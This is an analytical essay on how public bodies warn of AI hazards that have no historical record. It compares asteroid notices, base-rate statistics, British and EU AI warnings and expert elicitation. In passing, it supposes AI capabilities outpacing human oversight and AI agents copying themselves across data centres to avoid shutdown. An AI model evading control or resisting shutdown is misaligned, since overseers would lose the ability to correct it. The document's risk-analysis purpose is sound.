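# Hazard advisories for AI risks that have no historical base rate

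## What it means to warn of a hazard that has no record

A hazard advisory is a dated statement by a named body that a hazard may occur, addressed to people who can act on it. The AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, sent one to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. AISI wrote that "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" that on the current course AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham quoted the sentence to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Flood agencies and weather services can usually base their advisories on how often a hazard has occurred in the past. Much of what people fear from AI has no such record, so any probability in a warning has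 to come from another source.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not it has ever caused any. An attack on a power grid that an AI system plans and carries out is a hazard even if no such attack has happened yet. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Likelihood is the probability that the issuer of a warning gives to the event, in words or numbers, while confidence is how good the issuer judges the evidence for that probability to be. In AISI's sentence, "could" expresses a vague likelihood and "highly uncertain" expresses low confidence.

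A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. If a river has flooded a town in 12 of the past 100 years, the reference class is those 100 years and the base rate is 12%.

*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a policy paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". Its full definition, reproduced on the blog beSpacific, defines a hazard as any event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident. "Plausibly" is a low standard with no probability attached, so a danger with one chance in ten and a danger with one chance in a million might both qualify.

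### Advisories, forecasts, scenarios and alerts

A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by some date. Anyone can make one, and it need not be addressed to anyone. An advisory usually contains or relies on a forecast, but its issuer has also decided that particular people should hear it now. An advisory is interim if its issuer commits to revising or withdrawing it by a stated date or when specified evidence arrives.

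A scenario describes how events might unfold, and its author need not believe that they will. Planetary defence, the work of finding and preparing for asteroids that might hit the Earth, shows how closely a scenario can resemble a warning. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers and modellers set up on the United Nations' recommendation, uses the same format for real warnings and drills. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 PDC25* (2024), a drill notice about an invented asteroid, has a sender, addressees at the UN, an impact probability of 1.6%, an impact date in April 2041 and a corridor of places at risk that starts in the Barents Sea. IAWN repeated the word "exercise" across the top and put "hypothetical simulation" in the heading. Without those labels, a reader could hardly tell it from the real notice that IAWN sent in January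 2025.

An alert concerns an event that is under way or has just happened. Burnham told the same committee there was evidence that AI had helped in a cyberattack that forced services of Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the week before. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 likewise deals with AI agents that had already acted against real people and organisations during a test. Alerts and advisories overlap in practice, since an alert about one attack often includes a warning about the next. But unlike an advisory about an unprecedented event, an alert leaves a case that somebody can investigate and count.

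### A record, a tested model, or neither

How much to trust the probability in an advisory depends on the evidence the issuer had. Where the hazard has a usable record, the issuer can estimate the probability mostly by counting past events. *Is Predicting Existential Risks From Advanced AI Models Pointless?*, a newsletter article from The AI Pulse, contrasts hurricanes, for which meteorologists have decades of past storms to compare, with AI catastrophes, which have no relevant reference class. It concludes that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophes are unreliable. Even a hurricane record is a reliable guide only as long as the conditions that produced it continue.

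An issuer can sometimes estimate the probability of a hazard that has no record, as astronomers did for asteroid 2024 YR4. They discovered it with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across. They had no record of past impacts by this asteroid from which to calculate a rate, but they had measurements of its position and a theory of orbits that had been tested on many other bodies. Each measurement carries some error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. Modellers sample a large number of these orbits, run each one forward to the close approach on 22 December 2032, and take the share that hit the Earth as the impact probability.

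IAWN's rule is to notify the United Nations when the probability of impact passes 1% for an object larger than about 10 metres. It did so for asteroid 2024 YR4 on 29 January 2025, when the probability was 1.3%. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (IAWN, 2025) gave the date of the possible impact, the corridor at risk (from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia) and the expected damage, with blast effects up to 50 kilometres from the point of impact. It also explained that the estimate would change as telescopes followed the asteroid until early April 2025, after which they would lose sight of it until June 2028. IAWN wrote that by early April the probability might climb to "a couple tens of percent" or, more likely, drop back below 1%.

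The warning was plainly interim. Soon afterwards the network's steering committee agreed what would prompt another formal notice, according to the summary of its twentieth meeting (IAWN, 2025). IAWN would issue one if the impact probability rose above 10%, the threshold for planning on the ground, or fell below 1%, which would count as an all-clear. If neither had happened by the time the asteroid faded from view, IAWN would report the last figure it had.

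The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose before it fell. NASA's *Dark Skies Bring New Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4, Lower Impact Probability* (2025) put it at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency's own estimate reached 2.8% the same day, just above the 2.7% that the asteroid Apophis briefly reached in 2004 (ESA, 2025). Apophis is much bigger, at about 375 metres, and *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) ranks it as the most significant real event in planetary defence for the next two decades. One night of new data then cut NASA's figure for 2024 YR4 to 1.5%. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ended the warning on 24 February, putting the probability at 0.004%, or one in 26,000.

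When an asteroid comes close and misses, the method should produce a probability that climbs and then collapses, even though this can look like a false alarm. On the day, the asteroid could be anywhere within some region of space. If the Earth takes up one hundredth of that region, and better measurements halve the region while the Earth is still inside it, the Earth now takes up two hundredths and the probability has doubled. Further measurements shrink the region until it no longer touches the Earth, and the probability drops to almost nothing. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this pattern as well understood, and IAWN had told its addressees in January that the probability could rise or fall.

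The estimated risk to the Moon followed the same sequence more slowly. NASA put the chance of a lunar impact at 0.8% in February 2025, and the estimate was 4% when the asteroid faded from view. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it again in February 2026, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reported that the new observations ruled out a lunar impact. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that eight new position measurements cut the uncertainty in one coordinate of the 2032 encounter from 23,000 kilometres to 720. It also rules out any impact with the Earth for the next 100 years.

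The model estimated the likelihood of an impact much better than its severity. IAWN could not narrow its estimate of the asteroid's size without radar, infrared or spacecraft observations, and a 90-metre asteroid would do much more damage than a 40-metre one. But whether the asteroid would hit depended on one measurable thing, its position on a known date, and everyone involved knew which observations would settle the question and roughly when they would arrive.

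Many AI hazards have neither a record nor a model of this quality. Nobody has equations for calculating the probability that one of today's AI systems will disable a power grid. Analysts can break such a harm into steps and estimate the probability of each, but no such breakdown has a history of successful predictions comparable to that of orbital mechanics. Researchers also have no single quantity they could measure more and more precisely until the probability of the harm went to zero or one. An issuer can therefore promise to reassess the hazard in six months, but not that the answer will probably be clear by then, as IAWN could.

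### Why AI incident counts do not fill the gap

Some AI harms do have a record. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Those figures are a reasonable starting point for estimating roughly how many entries the database will gain next year.

It is less clear how well these counts measure harm. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* compares them with those of an OECD monitor, which counted 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the database recorded in the whole of the previous year. The OECD's monthly average had already been above 300 for some time, so a sudden surge cannot explain the gap. The two projects must differ widely in what they collect or in what they treat as one incident. Our World in Data's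 *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also cautions that the database's figures for earlier years keep changing. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses large language models to classify the database's incidents because careful human review of so many reports is becoming impractical.

Better records of AI incidents would help, but they would not yield a base rate for an unprecedented event. Notable recorded incidents include a deepfake video of Ukraine's president surrendering and the use of AI by American prisons to monitor inmates' calls. Counting such cases does not show how often an AI system will take down a power grid, just as counting shoplifting reports does not show how often banks collapse. Seismologists can estimate the frequency of great earthquakes from that of small ones because the two follow a regular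 relation that holds across many regions. Nobody has established such a relation for AI incidents, and there is some reason to doubt that one exists, since an attack on a grid requires skills and access that play no part in a chatbot's bad advice.

The database also doesn't record how often people used AI systems and nothing went wrong, so its counts can't be converted into rates. The rise from 233 to 362 could therefore come from more dangerous systems, heavier use of equally dangerous ones, or more diligent reporting.

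### What zero events can tell

An empty record is still a record, and statisticians have standard ways of using it. The best known is the rule of succession, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which puts the probability of an event at the next trial at

(events + 1) / (trials + 2).

Suppose no AI system has ever successfully attacked a power grid, and each year counts as one trial. After three years without an attack, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/5 (20%) probability of one in the coming year. After 70 such years, the probability falls to 1/72 (1.4%).

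The formula rests on an assumption about ignorance. Call the chance of an attack in any one year *p*, take it to be the same every year, and suppose that before the count begins every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally credible. The probability of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each quiet year shifts belief towards the lower values. Averaging *p* over the new beliefs gives

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

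where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With no data at all the answer is 50%. Laplace's rule thus starts from a coin toss, and three quiet years bring it down only to 20%, so a good deal of that 20% is the starting assumption and not the evidence. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1, and gives 12.5% for the same three years.

One can also set starting beliefs aside and ask which values of *p* would make the record surprising. If the annual chance were 63%, three quiet years would occur only about 5% of the time, and a higher chance would make them rarer still. So 63% is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound, the solution of (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05. A shortcut in many textbooks, 3 divided by the number of trials, gives a useless 100% here because it is an approximation for long records. There is no lower bound above zero, since a hazard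 that can never occur also leaves an empty record. Three quiet years are therefore consistent with any annual chance from zero to 63%. Getting the upper bound below 1% would take 299 quiet years.

All of this depends on when the count begins. The hazard in the table is the same throughout, and the number of attacks is always zero.

| Count starts in | Event-free years by 2026 | Laplace's rule for next year | 95% upper bound |
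|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field | 70 | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 2012, the first year in Our World in Data's incident series | 14 | 6.3% | 19% |
| 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT | 3 | 20% | 63% |
| 2025, on the view that only very recent AI agents could do it | 1 | 33% | 95% |

The choice of start year matters much more than the other choices. Moving it from 2023 to 1956 divides the 20% probability of at least one attack in the next 12 months by more than 14. Treating the three years as 36 monthly trials raises the 20% to 24%, and using the Jeffreys prior, as above, lowers it to 12.5%.

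The right row can't be calculated, because each start date assumes that the years since then resemble the coming year in the respects that matter for the hazard. That assumption is plainly false for 1956. No computer of the 1960s could have planned an attack on a grid, so those years are not evidence about a machine that can, and counting them lowers the probability without justification. Starting in 2023 is better, though AI systems have changed a great deal since then. Burnham told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. If that is right, and does not just reflect better detection, then even the months of a single year are not alike. Requiring a closer resemblance leaves fewer trials to count, and with none left, Laplace's rule returns to 50%.

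Choosing the start date is an instance of what philosophers and statisticians call the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and each class has its own frequency. An AI system's attack on a power grid would also be an AI-assisted cyberattack, of which Britain has already had some by Burnham's account. It would belong, too, to the class of attacks on power grids by any attacker, and to the class of first hostile uses of a new technology, which goes back centuries. The broad classes contain many cases that only loosely resemble the feared event, while the narrow classes that fit it well have few cases or none. The data don't determine how to weigh similarity against the number of cases, so somebody has to judge, and in the table above that judgement accounts for the difference between 1.4% and 33%. The first thing for an official to find out about a base rate for an AI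 harm that has never happened is which year the count starts in, and why.

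## The warnings public bodies have issued about AI

In 2026, several public bodies warned of AI harms that have little or no historical record. Someone who has to act on such a warning needs to know what the hazard is, when it might occur, how likely it is, how confident the issuer is, what evidence the issuer has, what to do, and when the warning expires. A likelihood means little without a time horizon. A 10% chance of an attack on the power grid this year justifies a very different budget from a 10% chance this century. A warning also needs an expiry date because AI changes quickly, and a warning that nobody withdraws will go out of date while still appearing to be in force.

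IAWN's notice about asteroid 2024 YR4 contained most of this information. The AI warnings contain less, and the gaps differ from issuer to issuer.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote the four-page letter that Burnham quoted to MPs. The letter is about the use of AI to build AI. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains the worry. AI companies increasingly let their own systems write code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose and test ideas. More capable AI can do more research, and that research can produce more capable AI. AISI would call this loop recursive self-improvement if it ever ran without any human involvement.

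The loop could cause trouble well before that point. AI could advance faster than people can measure what new systems can do, assess their risks and test safeguards, and abilities that help people carry out cyberattacks or misuse biology could arrive sooner. Inc. Russia, a business news site that covered the letter at length, writes that once AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss may affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models in-house for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments and outside researchers may learn late what the systems can do.

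AISI drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI was already substantially involved in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, though the company had not yet seen a new model developed entirely without people. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. At OpenAI's customer prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

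These figures measure how much work AI systems do, which is only loosely related to how fast research advances. A researcher who directs twelve times as much agent labour as in January will probably not make discoveries twelve times as fast, since agents can waste effort and someone still has to decide what is worth trying. AISI also acknowledged that many of the figures are developers' internal estimates.

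AISI's own tests give a more independent measure of capabilities. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI systems could complete on their own was doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, the tasks become almost three times as long at the slower rate and more than five times as long at the faster one. The strongest models released since February have improved faster still.

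AISI's central claim, however, compares the growth of capabilities with the growth of people's ability to oversee and control them, and all of these numbers concern capabilities. On oversight, The Straits Times quotes AISI as saying that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for substantially more capable systems. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of a German news report, adds that no known method can fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend. This is a good reason for caution, but a lack of evidence that safeguards will work isn't evidence that they will fail, and it can't be compared with a doubling time to determine whether capabilities are growing faster than oversight. Without a measured trend in oversight, it is hard to see how AISI could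 have calculated the probability that capabilities will outpace it.

The passages the press quoted contain no such probability, and the sentence Burnham read to MPs has only a vague "could". People who put the chance at 5% or at 60% could all have signed it. The phrase "on the current course" makes the claim conditional on companies and governments carrying on much as they are, so it could be right even if a change of policy averted the danger.

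Reporters did not agree on which words were AISI's. The Straits Times quotes the letter as saying that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, attributes the remark to Burnham, who may have been repeating the letter. A technical body's judgement and a politician's summary deserve different weight, but someone who had read only one of these reports could not have told which of the two the remark was.

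The press accounts are more definite about when progress might speed up than about when harm might occur. According to Inc. Russia, AISI wrote that using AI to develop AI could speed up technical progress considerably as early as 2027, but admitted that it did not know when the speed-up would come or how large it would be. A shortage of computing power, a lack of fresh training data or the inability of AI systems to interpret ambiguous results could slow progress. None of the accounts gives a date by which capabilities would outpace control.

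AISI promised to draft voluntary industry standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. At present, developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits. The press release with Burnham's response, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, promises details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Neither the press release nor the news reports give a date for AISI to review its warning.

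Eleven days before AISI wrote to Burnham, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They stated as a current fact that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". AISI, which tests the models itself, considered something close to this possible but highly uncertain.

### Warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks

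On 3 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, judged that AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and critical infrastructure includes power, water and health services. "Highly likely" stands for a range of percentages on a scale that British intelligence analysts share.

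Criminals have used ransomware against critical infrastructure for years. In 2021, for example, an attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline, to shut it down. Only the AI element is new, and the phrase "feature in" requires little AI involvement. Malware written with a chatbot's help might qualify, as might malware that queries an AI model while it runs. AI need not choose the target or direct the attack. The NCSC's judgement is therefore compatible with a very small probability that an AI system will plan and carry out an attack on a power grid by itself.

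Some of the most prominent versions of the warning left out the likelihood. The headline of the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* is "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", which sounds certain, refers to several attacks instead of one, and omits ransomware. The Straits Times presented the warning as advice that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure in the next two years. That advice could be sound even if an attack were unlikely.

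The NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses in their systems, and it called for urgent investment in resilience. Old, weak systems are a good reason to expect an attack to do damage, but they are weaker evidence about what malware criminals will have by 2028. The forecast runs to 2028, but the judgement has no separate confidence rating and no expiry date, and the NCSC could learn enough to change its mind long before the period ends. The attack on the work and pensions ministry later in November might fulfil the forecast, depending on what counts as AI-powered malware and as critical infrastructure.

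In June, the signals intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, had given a much shorter time frame. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in a rare joint statement, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, which relied on a Guardian report.

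It is unclear exactly what would happen within months. The agencies expected the most advanced AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally change both cyberattack and defence. They also expected AI to lower barriers for attackers and make attacks faster and more complex. No single event would show that this change was complete, and "months" might mean three or twenty. The Decoder's opening sentence refers more definitely to AI models capable of taking down governments and businesses, but the words it quotes from the agencies do not go that far. The quoted words include no probability or expression of doubt, so taken literally they express near certainty about something vague.

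The warnings in the agencies' joint statement also contain no evidence, though the agencies may have had some that they couldn't publish. American intelligence agencies had early access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff were working with the National Security Agency, the American member of the group. Shortly before the statement, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from the two models on the advice of national security authorities. Business leaders couldn't check what the agencies knew and had to decide how far to trust them.

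The agencies urged leaders in business and politics to "act now" and to treat cyber risk as a "core business risk and leadership responsibility". A water company can learn from this advice who should be in charge of the problem, but not which of its systems to replace first.

The British agency in the group is GCHQ, the NCSC's parent body, so the same organisation backed both "months" in June and "by 2028" in November. The two are consistent because the June statement is about what AI models will be able to do, while the November judgement is about criminals using them in an attack. A capability can exist for a year or more before someone uses it to attack a hospital. But a company director who read both as dates for an attack would conclude that the danger had receded between June and November.

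British ministers had already written to businesses in April about AI and cyberattacks, focusing mostly on the present. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) explained that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new AI models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses. Testers can check a claim like this without a forecast by giving a current model flawed software and seeing whether it finds the flaw. A business can then act on the result without knowing the probability of an attack by any particular year.

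### The National Risk Register

The British government has a method for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened, whereas AISI and the Five Eyes agencies gave no probabilities in the passages that reached the press. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It is for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and charities. The new edition came out on 14 July with added scenarios for cyberattacks on digital infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Another new scenario is a mass computer outage like the one in 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of machines.

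The register first sets out a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, a bad but plausible version of the event. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, from an earlier edition, defines likelihood as the percentage chance that this scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* sets that period at two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and five years for accidents and natural hazards. Departments estimate the percentage for accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, analysts consider whether anyone intends such an attack, whether they could carry it out and how vulnerable the target is. They can do this for an attack nobody has tried, but the estimate then depends heavily on their judgement.

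The percentage becomes a score from 1 to 5. In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023), the scores stood for these bands:

| Score | Chance of the scenario in the assessment period |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

Each of the three middle bands covers a fivefold range of probabilities, so analysts can agree on a score even when their estimates differ considerably. That helps with risks that have no record, but even with bands this wide, the score depends on the start date chosen. Laplace's rule, extended from one year to two, gives a probability of 1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 3) after *n* years without an event. For an AI system's attack on a power grid, a count that starts in 1956 gives 2.7% over two years and a score of 3. Starting in 2012 gives 12% and a score of 4, and starting in 2023 gives 33% and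 a score of 5.

The different assessment periods also make scores hard to compare. Suppose a flood and a cyberattack each have a 2% chance of occurring in any year. The flood has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while the cyberattack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3. A planner who compared only the scores would think the flood more likely.

The lowest of the 2023 bands also covers a wide range of probabilities. A scenario with a one-in-a-thousand chance and one with a one-in-a-million chance would both score 1. The difference may not matter much for an ordinary accident, but for a catastrophe that could kill millions, it would change the expected number of deaths a thousandfold.

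How the UK government classifies a hazard affects whether it receives such a score. In February 2026 an MP or peer asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. Chronic risks are long-running pressures, which the government examines separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, while the register concentrates on more immediate, acute risks. The chronic category fits many effects of AI, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people see online. It fits a sudden loss of control less well, since that would happen at a particular time and someone could in principle estimate the chance of it happening within two years.

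The government's approach has a reasonable defence. The Cabinet Office explains that the classified assessment is meant to capture a representative range of risks, not every risk, so that officials can plan for common consequences whatever the cause. A region without electricity needs generators and working hospitals whether a storm, a criminal gang or an AI system cut the power, so planners can usefully prepare for a blackout without estimating how likely an AI system is to cause one. The argument is weaker where the consequences would be unfamiliar. Plans for storms would not help much if AI agents were copying themselves from one data centre to another to avoid being shut down.

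The register has no expiry date, but the 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions each replaced the one before, so a business that uses it can at least find out which assessment is current.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 reviews the scientific evidence and was written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report says that advances in AI capabilities "may pose further risks that have not yet materialized", a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It calls understanding the mechanisms, severity and likelihood of such risks essential.

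The International AI Safety Report divides the risks of AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories do not separate risks that have a historical record from those that do not. Misuse, for example, includes deepfakes, which are common enough to count, and AI-assisted biological attacks, which have no comparable record. An official looking for a base rate therefore has to check each hazard separately.

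The authors describe a range of trajectories for AI up to 2030. Progress might slow or level off, continue at its current pace, or accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The authors don't assign probabilities to these paths, which makes them closer to scenarios than forecasts. A health ministry could test its plans against all of them, but it couldn't work out from the report how much money to set aside for sharp acceleration.

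Readers who have to set a budget need some estimate of how likely each AI trajectory is. If the contributing experts supply none, officials will use their own, perhaps by treating the trajectories as equally likely or by planning only for the middle one. There is a case for leaving probabilities out, because the experts come from many countries and disagree about where AI is heading, and an average of their views might look like a consensus that does not exist. But they are presumably better placed than most officials to judge how likely each trajectory is.

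The report is meant to inform policy but contains no recommendations for particular policies. It has no formal expiry date, although the 2026 edition succeeded one from January 2025.

### Qualified alerts under the EU AI Act

Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act sets out a procedure for warnings about general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. A panel of independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for being classed as a model with "systemic risk". That classification brings extra legal duties for the company that provides the model.

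According to the text of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu, an alert must contain at least a point of contact at the model's provider, a description of the relevant facts and of the panel's reasons, and any other information the panel considers relevant. The panel could include a probability, a time horizon, a confidence rating or an expiry date under "other information", but it does not have to.

The panel can warn of a risk without estimating its probability, even though the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This makes more sense given that an alert can lead to an investigation. After informing the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states, the Commission may assess the matter, including by asking the company for documents and testing the model. If the panel had to give a probability first, it would need some of the evidence that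 the investigation is supposed to collect. A suspicion with reasons is a sensible standard for starting an inquiry, though it would be a poor basis for taking a model off the market, which the Act also allows the Commission to request in some circumstances.

The procedure requires naming a provider's point of contact, so it suits hazards that come from a particular model. AISI's worry about AI research speeding up across several companies at once has no single provider, so the panel would have to recast it as a suspicion about one company's model or send several alerts.

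The procedure was slow to become usable. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts from that August until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But the panel that sends the alerts didn't exist for the first ten of those twelve months. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026, with 60 experts, the maximum under the implementing rules on EUR-Lex, serving two-year terms.

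artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* describes the alerts as one part of the panel's work, along with advice on systemic risks, on the classification of models and on methods of testing them. There is no public sign so far that the panel has sent an alert. Article 90 does not require the panel or the Commission to publish one, however, so this is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

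### The warnings compared

Only the NCSC and the register's compilers give a likelihood, a time horizon and a reasonably definite event together. Among the issuers of specific warnings here, only AISI clearly separates how confident it is from how likely the event is. The table gives the NCSC's judgement as worded, and the letter and the Five Eyes statement as the press reported them. The register's row follows the method of earlier editions, and the last row shows what EU law requires an alert to contain.

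| Warning | Hazard | Time horizon | Likelihood | Confidence | Evidence | Action advised | Expiry or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI letter, November 2026 | AI capabilities outpace oversight and control | Faster progress possibly from 2027; no date for harm | "could" | "highly uncertain" | Company data and AISI's own research | Voluntary standards, still to come | None |
| NCSC judgement, November 2026 | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | By 2028 | "highly likely" | None | Longstanding weaknesses in IT systems | Urgent investment in resilience | None |
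| Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | AI transforms cyberattack and defence | "months" | None; worded as near certain | None | None | "act now"; make cyber risk a leadership responsibility | None |
| National Risk Register, July 2026 | Reasonable worst case of each acute risk | 2 years if malicious, otherwise 5 | Percentage, scored 1 to 5 | Not part of the score | Data, modelling and expert analysis | Emergency planning | Next edition |
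| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks | Trajectories to 2030 | None for the trajectories | No single rating | Review of research | None | Next edition |
| EU qualified alert | Suspected risk from a particular model | Optional | Optional | Optional | Relevant facts and reasons | Optional | Optional |

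## Probabilities from expert judgement

An issuer with neither a usable record nor a tested model can still ask people who know the subject. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining their probability judgements. Volcanologists and nuclear engineers have relied on it for decades. A good procedure prevents errors such as two experts answering different questions without noticing, or a junior expert deferring to a famous colleague, but it cannot supply knowledge that the experts lack.

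### From a question to a number

The organisers first define the event precisely enough that someone could later decide whether it had happened. "An AI attack on the power grid" is too vague, like the NCSC's "AI-powered malware", because two experts could picture quite different events. A usable definition might be that before the end of 2028 an AI system chooses and carries out the steps of an attack that cuts power to at least 100,000 British households for an hour or more. The organisers would also have to name someone to rule on how much of the attack the AI system had carried out.

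Even carefully worded questions are sometimes ambiguous or impossible to score. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to estimate 14 future quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish at one site. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions, yet two were ambiguous. The researchers could not score another, about stranded turtles, because the reporting method changed during the study.

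The next step is to choose the panel. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, recommend 10 to 20 experts for trials of rare-disease treatments, another field with little data. They warn that years of experience and publication records are poor predictors of who will estimate well. Someone can know a subject thoroughly and still struggle to apply that knowledge to a new situation or to express uncertainty in numbers. People eager to take part may also hold stronger opinions than those who decline. AI panels are especially prone to this problem because many of the best-informed people work for the companies whose products the panel would assess, and others entered the field because they were already worried about AI.

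The choice of forecasters can change the estimate. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, compared specialists in biological risk with superforecasters, people with a track record of accurate forecasts, in a tournament about catastrophes. The superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of catastrophic and extinction-level biological events, though not of natural pandemics. An issuer could therefore lower its headline figure by inviting more superforecasters.

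Each expert then answers privately, before hearing from anyone else. Many organisers ask for four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best estimate, and the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the two extremes. Hemming's team chose this format because it had reduced overconfidence in earlier experiments.

Experts pick different confidence levels for their ranges, so the analyst rescales every range to a common level, which was 80% in the reef study. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 80 and divides it by the expert's stated confidence. This method works less well for small probabilities. Suppose an expert's best estimate for the grid attack is 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 5% and 50% confidence. Rescaling to 80% gives a range from −0.44% to 7.4%. The analyst has to cut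 this range off at zero, which discards the expert's lower bound.

A facilitator now shows the panel everyone's estimates without names and asks people at both extremes for their reasons. In the reef study, this took ten days of emails. One participant had entered 60 for the density of starfish and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. An error of two decimal places would be much harder to spot in a probability well below 1%.

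Finally, the experts give a second private estimate and the analyst combines the answers. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round of the reef study, 45 changed at least one estimate. Hemming and colleagues found that the combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and that discussion improved both. This is good evidence for using the procedure on familiar, measurable quantities, but weaker evidence for using it to estimate the chance of a one-in-a-thousand AI disaster. The true values in the reef study were known within about seven months, while experts judging AI disasters have no monitoring data to consult and may never find out how wrong they were.

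### Delphi and IDEA

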